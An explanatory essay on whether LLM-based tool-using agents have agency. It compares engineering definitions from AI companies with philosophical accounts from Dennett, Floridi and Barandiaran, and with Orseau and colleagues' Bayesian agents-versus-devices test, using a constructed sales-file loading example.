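# Judging whether tool-using AI systems have agency, whatever they are built from

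## What a tool-using AI agent consists of, and what is being asked about it

In current usage, an AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps with little human direction and acts on things outside itself, such as files, databases or websites. Most systems now called agents contain a large language model, a program that continues the text it is given. Ordinary software around the model passes it text, carries out the actions its output specifies and feeds the results back. Companies use these systems to write code, answer customers' queries and extract information from documents.

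Philosophers and biologists used the word "agent" long before these products existed, for a thing that acts rather than one that events merely happen to. They call the capacity that distinguishes the two "agency". In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they find roughly that idea in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. The questions here are whether a program built around a language model has this capacity, and whether anyone can tell from what the program does and would do, without regard to how its makers built it.

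### The parts, and the loop that joins them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides a tool-using AI agent into a model, a harness that runs the system step by step, and a scaffold that adds tools, memory and access to other services. Common usage often doesn't distinguish the harness from the scaffold, and "scaffold" can mean all the software around the model.

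A language model by itself only produces output. To let it act, developers describe a set of tools in its input text (the prompt), along with a format for requesting one. When the model's output matches that format, the software that runs the model (the scaffold) executes the request, known as a tool call. The request may be a search, a piece of code or a message to another program's interface (an API). The scaffold then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat, and use it to distinguish an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer has fixed the possible steps and their order beforehand. By "plan" they mean only that the model produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had written them. They don't use the word to imply anything about the underlying mechanism.

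In a constructed example, a retail company wants yesterday's sales file in its database by 6 a.m. and gives the job to System L. The system's model has five tools: list a folder, read a file, run a script, load a file into the database, and send a message to the engineer on call. One night's exchange between the model and its tools might go as follows.

1. At 2 a.m. a timer starts the scaffold, which sends the model the instruction, the tool descriptions and the column names that the database expects.
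2. The model writes a sentence to the effect that it must first find the file, then a call to list the incoming folder. The scaffold runs the call and adds the listing to the prompt. It shows a file with yesterday's date.
3. The model calls for the first twenty lines of the file. One column has the heading "cust_no", where the database expects "customer_id".
4. The model writes a short script to rename the column, and the scaffold runs it.
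5. The model calls the loading tool. The database returns an error, because the dates in the file put the day before the month.
6. The model writes a second script, which reorders the dates. Once that has run, it calls the loading tool again, and the database reports 48,210 new rows.
7. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the scaffold ends the run.

Nobody wrote the date repair into the scaffold, which would have run the five tools in any order. The model's successive outputs determined the order, and each output depended on the results so far.

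An agent's memory of its task lies largely outside the model, which retains nothing of the run between calls. The scaffold sends the text again with each call, and the text gets a little longer each time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, explains that the length matters because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for input and output together, and a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. The scaffold therefore has to manage what stays in the prompt. It may also keep notes in files for the model to read later.

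The sentence the model wrote in step 2 before its tool call is a short example of chain of thought, the intermediate text a model produces before it answers or acts. Developers use this text to improve performance, and Reid and colleagues add that human or automated reviewers can inspect it. The loop can also run without chain of thought.

Some systems contain several models. Orchestration is how the system decides which model runs when, and on what input. Either code or another model can make these decisions. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The exception was commercial coding products, in which one agent starts several workers on parts of a job in parallel. In customer service, they more often found a router that hands a query to a specialist once, with only one agent active at a time.

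### Three questions under one word

Sellers choose what to call their products for commercial reasons and out of habit. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) says that the word "agent" is often metaphorical when applied to software and describes how the software looks from outside. The label also covers systems that their makers have deliberately restricted. Most of the AI-agent start-ups that Reid and colleagues know of supply tightly scoped products, and their study sees no contradiction in describing agents in "low-agency" roles, such as turning submitted documents into structured records.

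Capability is how difficult a task the system can complete, and how reliably. The research organisation METR, for instance, tests models mostly on software tasks and measures how long a task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on the hours a human professional would need. Much of a system's capability comes from training. Reid and colleagues call a scaffold necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, and they credit recent gains largely to developers training models specifically on multi-step plans and tool use.

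Agency is distinct from capability, and a system may have one without much of the other. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient can do very little, yet *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as a widely accepted model case of an agent. Conversely, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested at a symposium in May 2026 that current AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that meeting of philosophers and AI researchers, where much of the disagreement was about how much should be required for something to count as an agent. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy; intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions; rational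 agency adds the capacity to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. Anandi Hattiangadi of Stockholm University denied that language models are agents in any meaningful sense, because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions. She and Sebo could agree on every fact about System L's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because she requires what he calls intentional agency. A comparison of tool-using systems can start at the minimal level, which leaves open whether they are conscious or morally responsible.

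### A definition of agency in four parts

The definition that recurs most in this debate comes from cognitive science and robotics. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that existing definitions relied on terms as unclear as "agent" itself. A leading AI textbook, for example, defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, but left perceiving and acting unexplained. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions instead. Abel and colleagues split the third in two, which gives the four-part version.

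The first condition is individuality, which means that something must distinguish the system from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the system must draw this boundary itself, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because an observer finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever.

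An agent must also be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues call this interactional asymmetry, and they found it surprisingly hard to pin down. Supplying the energy cannot be the test, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do little better. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it look alike for nearly the whole descent. Their solution was to look for a change in the terms of the interaction:

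$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ the state of the environment, and $Q$ the set of conditions under which each affects the other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is not, because during some interval $T$ the agent's own state changes $p$, a part of $Q$. The diver's leg muscles turn standing on rock into free fall, and gravity then produces the rest of the motion. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the modeller is often free to choose what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

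The third requirement is that an agent acts according to norms or goals, which means it can fail at what it is doing, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person, but they are not actions because no norm applies to them. The converse case is a kitten being warmed by its mother. The warming meets a need set by the kitten's own body, but the mother is the one acting.

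The fourth condition is adaptation, which the two versions define differently. Abel and colleagues require that the system steer its experience in light of its goals. Barandiaran and colleagues include adaptation in a stricter full definition, in which an adaptive change must help maintain the processes that make up the system, and the norms must come from what the system needs to keep going. They add that a system that only meets norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising a function that somebody else fixed, should not serve as a model of agency. An ordinary thermostat could plausibly meet the looser condition but not the stricter one, since keeping the room at 20 degrees does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. System L is in a similar position, because the 6 a.m. deadline is the company's and the system would carry on as before if the file never arrived.

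*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports McGregor's 2016 objection that the 2009 definition resists mathematical treatment. Abel and colleagues raise a different objection to any account of this type. They argue that each of the four conditions can be applied only after someone has made a choice: where the boundary runs, which causal variables to use, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. They call these four choices a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output has a goal if the frame's standard for a meaningful goal is loose enough.

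### Function apart from build

To time twelve minutes, a cook can use a wind-up timer with a spring and gears, use a phone with a quartz crystal and software, or ask a child to watch the clock. The timer, the phone and the child all fit the same functional description, because each is given a number of minutes and signals when they have passed. A functional description covers how a thing's outputs depend on its inputs, history and circumstances, but not what the thing is made of. Multiple realisability is the claim that differently built systems can carry out the same function.

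The description of a system's function covers what the system would do under other conditions as well as what it does. A buzzer that always goes off after twelve minutes, whatever its dial shows, gives the same result as a kitchen timer set to twelve minutes, but turning the dial shows that their functions differ. Equal results on one occasion are therefore weak evidence of equal function. Keeping most of a system's parts does not guarantee equal function either. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent is not tied to one language model, so a user can replace the model and leave the surrounding software unchanged. The new model may well respond differently to the same prompt.

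The claim that agency itself belongs at the functional level is separate and disputed. The dispute is about how a system is organised, rather than whether it is made of living tissue or silicon. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they allow the processes that sustain an agent to be chemical reactions, patterns of neural activity or even social habits. But they insist on a certain kind of internal organisation, and they think a verdict from behaviour alone is much weaker than one based on a study of the mechanism. The symposium that Facal reports reached no consensus on whether functional terms are enough.

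The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, supplied a standard way to separate such descriptions. He held that a process like vision can be understood at three levels, which Abel and colleagues list as the computational, the algorithmic and the hardware level. The computational level describes what the process works out and why, which for the timer is that a set interval has passed. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as counting down to zero or up to a target. The hardware level describes the physical parts, such as gears or circuits. A functional description of an AI agent is closest to the computational level, while the agent's scaffold and chain of thought mostly belong to the algorithmic level. The fit is imperfect, because loading a file into a database is both a step in the procedure and an effect on the world. Abel and colleagues discuss Marr's levels alongside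 the stances of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a system by its physics, by its design, or by beliefs and desires.

### One job, four systems

System L is one of four constructed systems that could do the sales job. They differ in build as follows.

- System P is fixed code. At 2 a.m. it opens the expected folder, takes the file with yesterday's date and calls a language model once, with the file's column headings and the database's, to get a list of matching names. It then renames the columns and loads the file. If any step fails, it messages the engineer and stops.
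- System L is the model in a loop described above. It picks among its five tools, writes a little reasoning before each call, and goes on until it produces a message without a call.
- System C has a controller model and three worker models. One worker finds and reads files, another writes and runs scripts, and the third loads the database and sends messages. Each worker sees only what the controller passes to it. The controller has no access to the files or the database; it reads the workers' reports and assigns the next piece of work.
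- System M has the same scaffold and the same five tools as L, and by stipulation it makes the same tool calls in the same circumstances. Its model writes no reasoning. The output at each step is the bare call, and whatever selects that call happens inside the model.

P contains a language model but is still a workflow as Reid and colleagues define the term. L differs from M only in the text it writes before each call. C uses four models to do roughly the work that L does with one. On an ordinary night, when the file arrives on time and only the column names need changing, all four systems leave the same rows in the database, so someone checking the table at six o'clock could not tell which had run.

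## The engineering view: a system is an agent when the model decides the next step

Most developers would call System L an agent and System P a workflow because the model's latest output determines the next step in L, while a programmer fixed the order of steps in P. They could tell this without watching either system run. When developers say that the model "decides" the next step, they need only mean that its output determines that step.

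### How developers draw the line

*Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a widely cited version of the distinction. In a workflow, models and tools run "through predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The guide calls both "agentic systems", so that adjective doesn't separate them. It describes most agents as just a model using tools in a loop, often with a cap on the number of rounds.

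OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents in nearly the same way. It excludes applications that contain a model but don't use it to control how the work proceeds, such as simple chatbots and programs that label reviews as positive or negative. It adds that an agent recognises when the job is complete and can stop and return control to the user after a failure.

Other documents from the same company use the words differently. In OpenAI's *Agent Builder*, a workflow combines agents, tools and control logic, so workflows contain agents instead of contrasting with them. OpenAI's *Building agents*, an introductory course, defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools for acting on a user's behalf. P arguably meets that definition because it changes a database on the company's instructions, and the definition doesn't depend on what determines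 the order of its steps.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents, defines agents in *What are agents?* as programs in which a model's outputs control the workflow. It treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of the workflow those outputs control.

| Stars | What the model's output controls | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the program's flow | Simple processor |
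| 1 | Which of two branches runs | Router |
| 2 | Which function runs, and with what arguments | Tool call |
| 2 | Whether the loop goes round again | Multi-step agent |
| 3 | Whether another agentic workflow starts | Multi-agent |
| 3 | Code that can define new tools or start other agents | Code agent |

The stars are only a rough guide, and Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* gives the multi-step agent three stars instead of two. L fits several rows, because its model picks the tools, keeps the loop going and writes code, which one of the tools runs. C belongs with the multi-agent systems. P sits at or near the bottom, since its model returns a list of matching column names and ordinary code does the rest. The list has a slight effect on the flow, because a wrong match would make the load fail and P would message the engineer instead of finishing, but it would be odd to count that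 as control.

### What the definition is good for

Anyone applying the engineering view needs only the source code. P's code is a list of instructions with one call to a model in the middle, and L's is a short loop. There is no need to settle whether the model has beliefs or desires, or to wait for an unusual night to see how the system behaves. OpenAI lets customers run an agent's loop on its servers or inside their own application, and the choice doesn't change the verdict.

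The owner can also use the verdict to get a rough idea of cost. In the run described earlier, L's model produced seven outputs, each from a longer prompt than the last, while P's model would have produced one. C would probably cost even more than L. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent where they can, because splitting the work too early adds prompts, records to read and points where someone must give approval.

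Failure is the next thing the owner can anticipate. Anthropic warns that errors in an agent can compound, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how fast. Suppose that each step goes right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and that nothing ever repairs a mistake. The probability that twenty steps all go right is then

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

Agents can repair mistakes, as L did when the database rejected the dates, so the real figure may be much better. Still, a short fixed sequence has fewer points where it can fail. Hugging Face recommends plain code when it can handle every request and calls the result 100 per cent reliable, which overstates how reliable code is.

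Supervision differs too. A programmer can review P's steps before its first night, but nobody can review L's steps until the model produces them, so L's checks have to happen during the run or be built into the tools. Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. OpenAI suggests rating each tool by whether it changes anything, whether the change can be reversed, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The software can then pause for a check before a risky call, so L might pause before the database load but not before listing a folder.

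The companies base all of this advice on their own and their customers' projects. A trial of the same job built both ways would be better evidence, but the reasons behind the advice are easy to follow and apply to almost any system with a loop like L's.

### When the model picks from a menu

Suppose a shop asks a model to label each incoming email as a question, a refund request or a technical problem. The shop's software then runs one of three procedures that a programmer wrote in advance, and the model's label determines which one.

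Anthropic calls this routing and classes it as a workflow, while Hugging Face would give it one star. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which a triage model passes the customer to one of three specialists, and calls it a multi-agent system. OpenAI's specialists are models with their own tools and may be able to hand the customer back, but the three companies still put much the same choice by a model in different categories.

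L also has a menu, since it can call only the five tools a programmer supplied. Unlike the email sorter, though, its model chooses repeatedly in light of earlier results. Six choices among five tools allow $5^6=15{,}625$ different sequences, not counting what the model can put into each call, and the script tool accepts programs that nobody at the company has thought of. Picking a branch and directing a process seem to differ in degree, which favours Hugging Face's scale over a two-way split.

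System C is harder to classify. Anthropic describes an "orchestrator-workers" pattern in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks that depend on the input and delegates them to other models. Anthropic lists this pattern as a workflow, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition, because a model that sets the subtasks is largely directing the process. Perhaps Anthropic calls it a workflow because code still fixes the overall sequence of dividing the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. C's controller decides more than that central model does, since it assigns each new piece of work after reading the last report. C is therefore an agent on Anthropic's definition, even if the list of patterns suggests otherwise.

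OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes another way to mix code and model. The model writes a short program with loops and conditions, OpenAI's servers run it, and the program calls the tools. In one example, the program looks up a product's stock and demand, then works out any shortage. While the program runs, its path is as fixed as P's, but the model wrote that path a moment earlier. OpenAI recommends the feature for stages with predictable control flow, and direct tool calls where each result should influence the model's next decision. The natural description is a workflow inside an agent, provided "predefined" means fixed before the whole run starts, when the model has not yet written anything.

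### Permission to act alone

A system that works through the night with nobody watching may seem more of an agent than one that keeps asking for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues for keeping these things apart. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The essay grades autonomy by the role that remains for the user, who may be a person or another AI system:

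1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
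5. As an observer, the user can read the agent's log and switch it off, but cannot otherwise change what it does.

A developer can put the same agent, with the same model and tools, at any of these levels. L, as built, is roughly at level 4, assuming it messages the engineer only when it is stuck. Its developer could move it to level 3 by requiring it to discuss its plan with the engineer, or to level 5 by removing the messages and leaving only an off-switch. P also runs alone at 2 a.m. and messages the engineer only when a step fails. The two systems have about the same permission to act unsupervised, but only L's model decides the next step.

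The essay's example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that can call only a calculator and processes sums all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency here seems to grow with the number of tools, which also differs from the engineering view. If P's programmer added ten more tools to its fixed sequence, P would gain none of L's control over the next step.

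The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. To get one, the developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with a documented argument that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. Giving the agent a new tool for changing a database could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

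The essay accepts that reading an agent's code is an easy preliminary check, but code alone doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. It therefore suggests an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, they place it at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches the threshold. This method is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A weak model and a strong one in the same scaffold could end up at different levels because the weak one needs more help.

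### Minimum requirements without a language model

The definitions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face all concern language models, though AI researchers used the word "agent" for decades before these models existed. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that competing definitions make research hard to compare and may mislead policymakers. Bent proposes that, at minimum, an agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps while adapting to what it finds, and keep a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. Systems that meet these requirements can then be graded on five dimensions, including autonomy. Bent calls the result "agenticness" and does not address the philosophical question of agency.

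A robot vacuum cleaner passes, since it maps the rooms, works around obstacles and returns to its charger. It would fail Hugging Face's definition because it has no language model. P has a lasting effect on the database, but it doesn't adapt its steps to what it finds or keep any representation to guide its next decision. L passes if its record only has to last through one run, but not if the record has to last until the next night, because L starts afresh at 2 a.m.

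Bent says that the framework focuses on fundamental characteristics and isn't tied to specific implementations, but also that implementation details can put two similar systems on different sides of the line. These claims can both be true if the details matter only because they change what the system does. That explanation doesn't work for the engineering view, because its verdict can change while the system's behaviour stays the same.

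### The same decisions in code or in weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how it responds to a prompt. Developers can move decisions from code into weights. For example, they could take L's scaffold and train its model on thousands of records of P at work until, whatever the tools return, the model calls for the same actions as P in the same order. When a step fails, the model would call for a message to the engineer and end the run, as P does. An inspector would find a loop in which the model's output determines every step. On the engineering view, the system is an agent, though it does exactly what P does.

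The company could also move L's decisions from weights into code. It could study a year of L's runs and write a branch for every situation in them, for example to rename a column, reorder dates, or wait ten minutes for a late file. The resulting program would be a workflow, but it would do what L does on every night like those in the records.

The objection can be put exactly in terms of a policy, the rule by which a system maps what it has observed to what it does. Let $\pi(a\mid h)$ be the probability that a system takes action $a$ after a history $h$ of observations and actions. Two systems have the same policy when

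$$\pi_{\text{code}}(a\mid h)=\pi_{\text{weights}}(a\mid h)\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } h.$$

If two systems have the same policy but the engineering view can call one a workflow and the other an agent, its criterion depends partly on where the developers put the rule. Yet the two systems steer outcomes equally well in a given environment. So if agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and it belongs at the functional level, the criterion can't define agency.

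Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* treats the distinction as one between a policy and a script. It says that a language model "or other policy" can direct an agent, so an agent doesn't need a language model. The difficulty remains, because a script is also a policy in the sense just given.

Engineers can reasonably reply that the equation never holds in practice for a system like L, though it could in principle. L's model accepts a limited number of tokens, so a table could list every possible prompt with the probability of each response. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of just 1,000 tokens, so nobody will ever write that table. Any coded copy of L will cover the situations its programmers foresaw and a few more. Hugging Face gives the example of a surfing company's customer who can come on Monday but has forgotten a passport, may arrive as late as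 Wednesday, and wants to know about surfing on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. No prepared branch is likely to fit. In the sales job, the file might arrive one night inside a compressed archive, or as two halves with different headings. L has a reasonable chance of handling either, while its coded copy would probably message the engineer.

This makes the location of control useful evidence, and it may be all the evidence someone needs to decide how to build or supervise a system. But if L is an agent because it copes with situations nobody foresaw, the reply has changed the criterion for agency from the location of control to the ability to cope, and the loop in the source code is a sign of that ability. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* already describes agents partly by their ability to recover from errors and persist toward a goal.

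The sign can mislead in both directions. The model trained to copy P sits in an agent's loop but can't cope with anything new. A route planner made entirely of ordinary code can find a good way round a road closure its programmers never imagined, because they gave it a search method instead of a list of routes. Doing something different on a strange input isn't enough either, since a faulty model might delete the compressed archive. The response has to help get the sales into the database by six. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the system's circumstances and see what happens.

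## The view that agency is whatever a goal explains best

Suppose the sales file arrives one night in a compressed archive. An engineer could predict System L's next step by working through the model's arithmetic, which takes billions of operations for each word. Or she could assume that L is trying to get the sales into the database by six, see an archive in its folder listing, and conclude that it will write a script to unpack it. Assuming a goal takes her a few seconds, and she will probably be right. On one influential view, L is an agent because predictions based on an assumed goal succeed, whatever L is built from.

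### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett set out an early version of this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium.

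To take the intentional stance, an observer treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

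Dennett's claim is about belief, but it bears directly on agency. Philosophers commonly define agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that mental states such as goals can explain. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) combine that definition with Dennett's test. On their account, a system has goals to the extent that attributing goals to it helps predict what it does.

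The predictions don't have to be exact. A chess player typically has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and the intentional stance narrows the prediction to those. Likewise, the engineer can predict that L will write a script that unpacks the archive, but not its exact wording.

One worry is that this view makes belief depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people particle by particle, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Dennett replies that such Martians would still miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and a physical account of one set of movements doesn't show what all of them have in common. Similarly, L could rename a column with any of thousands of scripts,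 and a character-by-character account of one script doesn't show what they all have in common. An observer is free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter.

Dennett deliberately leaves materials and mechanism out of his account, but he doesn't think just any mechanism will do. A thermostat's control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other uses. These additions would require a vastly more complicated internal structure. Rich, predictable behaviour therefore limits how a system can be built, even if it doesn't determine which parts are used.

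### Agency at a stated level, without intelligence

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a different test in 2004, one that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. An observer first states a level of abstraction, the set of features through which he or she will describe the system. At that level, the system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
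- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether System L has autonomy or adapts depends on the level at which it is observed. If the observer counts the 2 a.m. timer as part of L, then L starts work by itself and has some autonomy; otherwise it only reacts to the timer. To an observer who sees only tool calls, L seems to change its rule after the database rejects the dates, since it now reorders them before loading. An observer who sees the weights and the whole prompt finds one fixed rule that turns each prompt into an output, and nothing that adapts. Floridi and Sanders accept this relativity and ask only that the observer state the level, which anticipates the argument of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a reference frame.

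They leave out mental states because they want to discuss the moral conduct of artificial agents without first settling whether those agents have minds. Their criteria don't mention goals either. A program could meet all three criteria by reacting to key presses, changing its display unprompted and rewriting its own rules at random, without pursuing any goal. The criteria therefore can't be sufficient for agency.

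Floridi later argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that current AI is a new kind of agency, not a new kind of intelligence, and a 2025 paper connects this idea to the multiple realisability of agency. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as solving problems and shaping outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Dennett would reject that contrast for any system that the intentional stance predicts well, because he thinks such a system has intentions in the only sense there is.

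Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, finds the slogan about freeing agency from intelligence catchy but wrong, and objects that ChatGPT isn't a free-standing system. Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including Floridi's 2023 editorial, assumes that artificial systems can act and never asks how that is possible. Multiple realisability doesn't answer Wong's objection, because even if many kinds of thing can realise agency, we still need a way to tell which things do.

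### Any behaviour fits some goal

Dennett's test seems to count far too many things as agents. We could describe a rock rolling downhill as wanting to reach the bottom, and it always gets there. Dennett himself gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. By staying where it is, the lectern does what a rational agent with that belief and desire would do.

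The objection is easy to state in mathematical terms. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and a rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected total. Let the utility be zero whatever happens. Then every policy has an expected total of zero, which is also the maximum, so every system is perfectly rational. Anyone who denies that a reward of zero everywhere is a goal can have a tailored one instead. For a system that always responds to history $h$ with action $\pi(h)$, define

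$$u(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a utility function is tailored to a system's behaviour, the system gets maximum utility whatever it does. For example, a faulty copy of System P that deletes the sales file every night would perfectly maximise the utility function tailored to it.

Neither goal helps predict what the system will do. Zero reward permits every action. The tailored reward does pick out one course of action, but nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system does. Dennett gives the same answer about the lectern. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and its beliefs and desires were chosen afterwards to fit.

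The rock needs a slightly different answer, because "it wants to get down" does predict something, though physics predicts more. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that anyone who says a falling stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws give the path directly. So a goal explanation counts in favour of agency only if it does better than a mechanical one.

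A goal could explain behaviour better by being simpler or more accurate than other explanations, or by bringing together behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* develops the last idea with an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. A thermostat would presumably fail this condition, since one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

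L meets this standard better than the thermostat does. Renaming a column, reordering dates and unpacking an archive are different operations, but they belong together because each brings the sales data closer to being in the database. The same weights produce all three, but they would also produce a poem or a recipe in response to another prompt, so the weights don't explain why these operations belong together.

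### A contest between agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the competition into a calculation. They assume that someone has already identified the system, which receives an input $x_t$ and gives an output $y_t$ at each time step. Their method has four steps.

1. List the possible devices. A device is any rule that gives probabilities for the next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. Each device $d$ gets a prior weight $w_d$, and the weighted average of their predictions is the device mixture, $M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x)$.
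2. List the possible goals. For each goal $u$, work out the best actions in the environment, and suppose that an agent takes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging over all values of $\varepsilon$ allows for agents of every level of skill and gives a prediction $\pi_u$.
3. Average over the goals in the same way, to get the agent mixture $M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$.
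4. Give the two mixtures equal odds to begin with and apply Bayes' rule, so that the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The goals were to reach one balloon or another. The devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different fixed rules. The researchers drew the paths themselves and calculated how well each mixture predicted them. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

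| The triangle's path | Devices | Agents | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives even higher odds, since the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions were unlikely to lead there. For the random path, the probability of a device is 0.92, but this doesn't mean that any device explains the path well, because both mixtures predict it badly and the method has no third option.

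On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to another. Agents with one fixed goal scored 92.14 on it, against 64.49 for devices. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, their score fell to 30.30 and the verdict flipped from device to agent. The verdict therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer thinks to include.

The result also depends on the prior weights. In principle one could include every computable device and give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that short programs count for more. But one of those programs is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can therefore be described as a device using only a fixed number of extra bits, and the agent explanation can never have an advantage larger than that. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing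 time as well. This favours agents, because the time they spend planning isn't counted, and everything may then look like an agent. To restore the balance, they suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals. They describe the result as a subjective probability, relative to an observer's assumptions.

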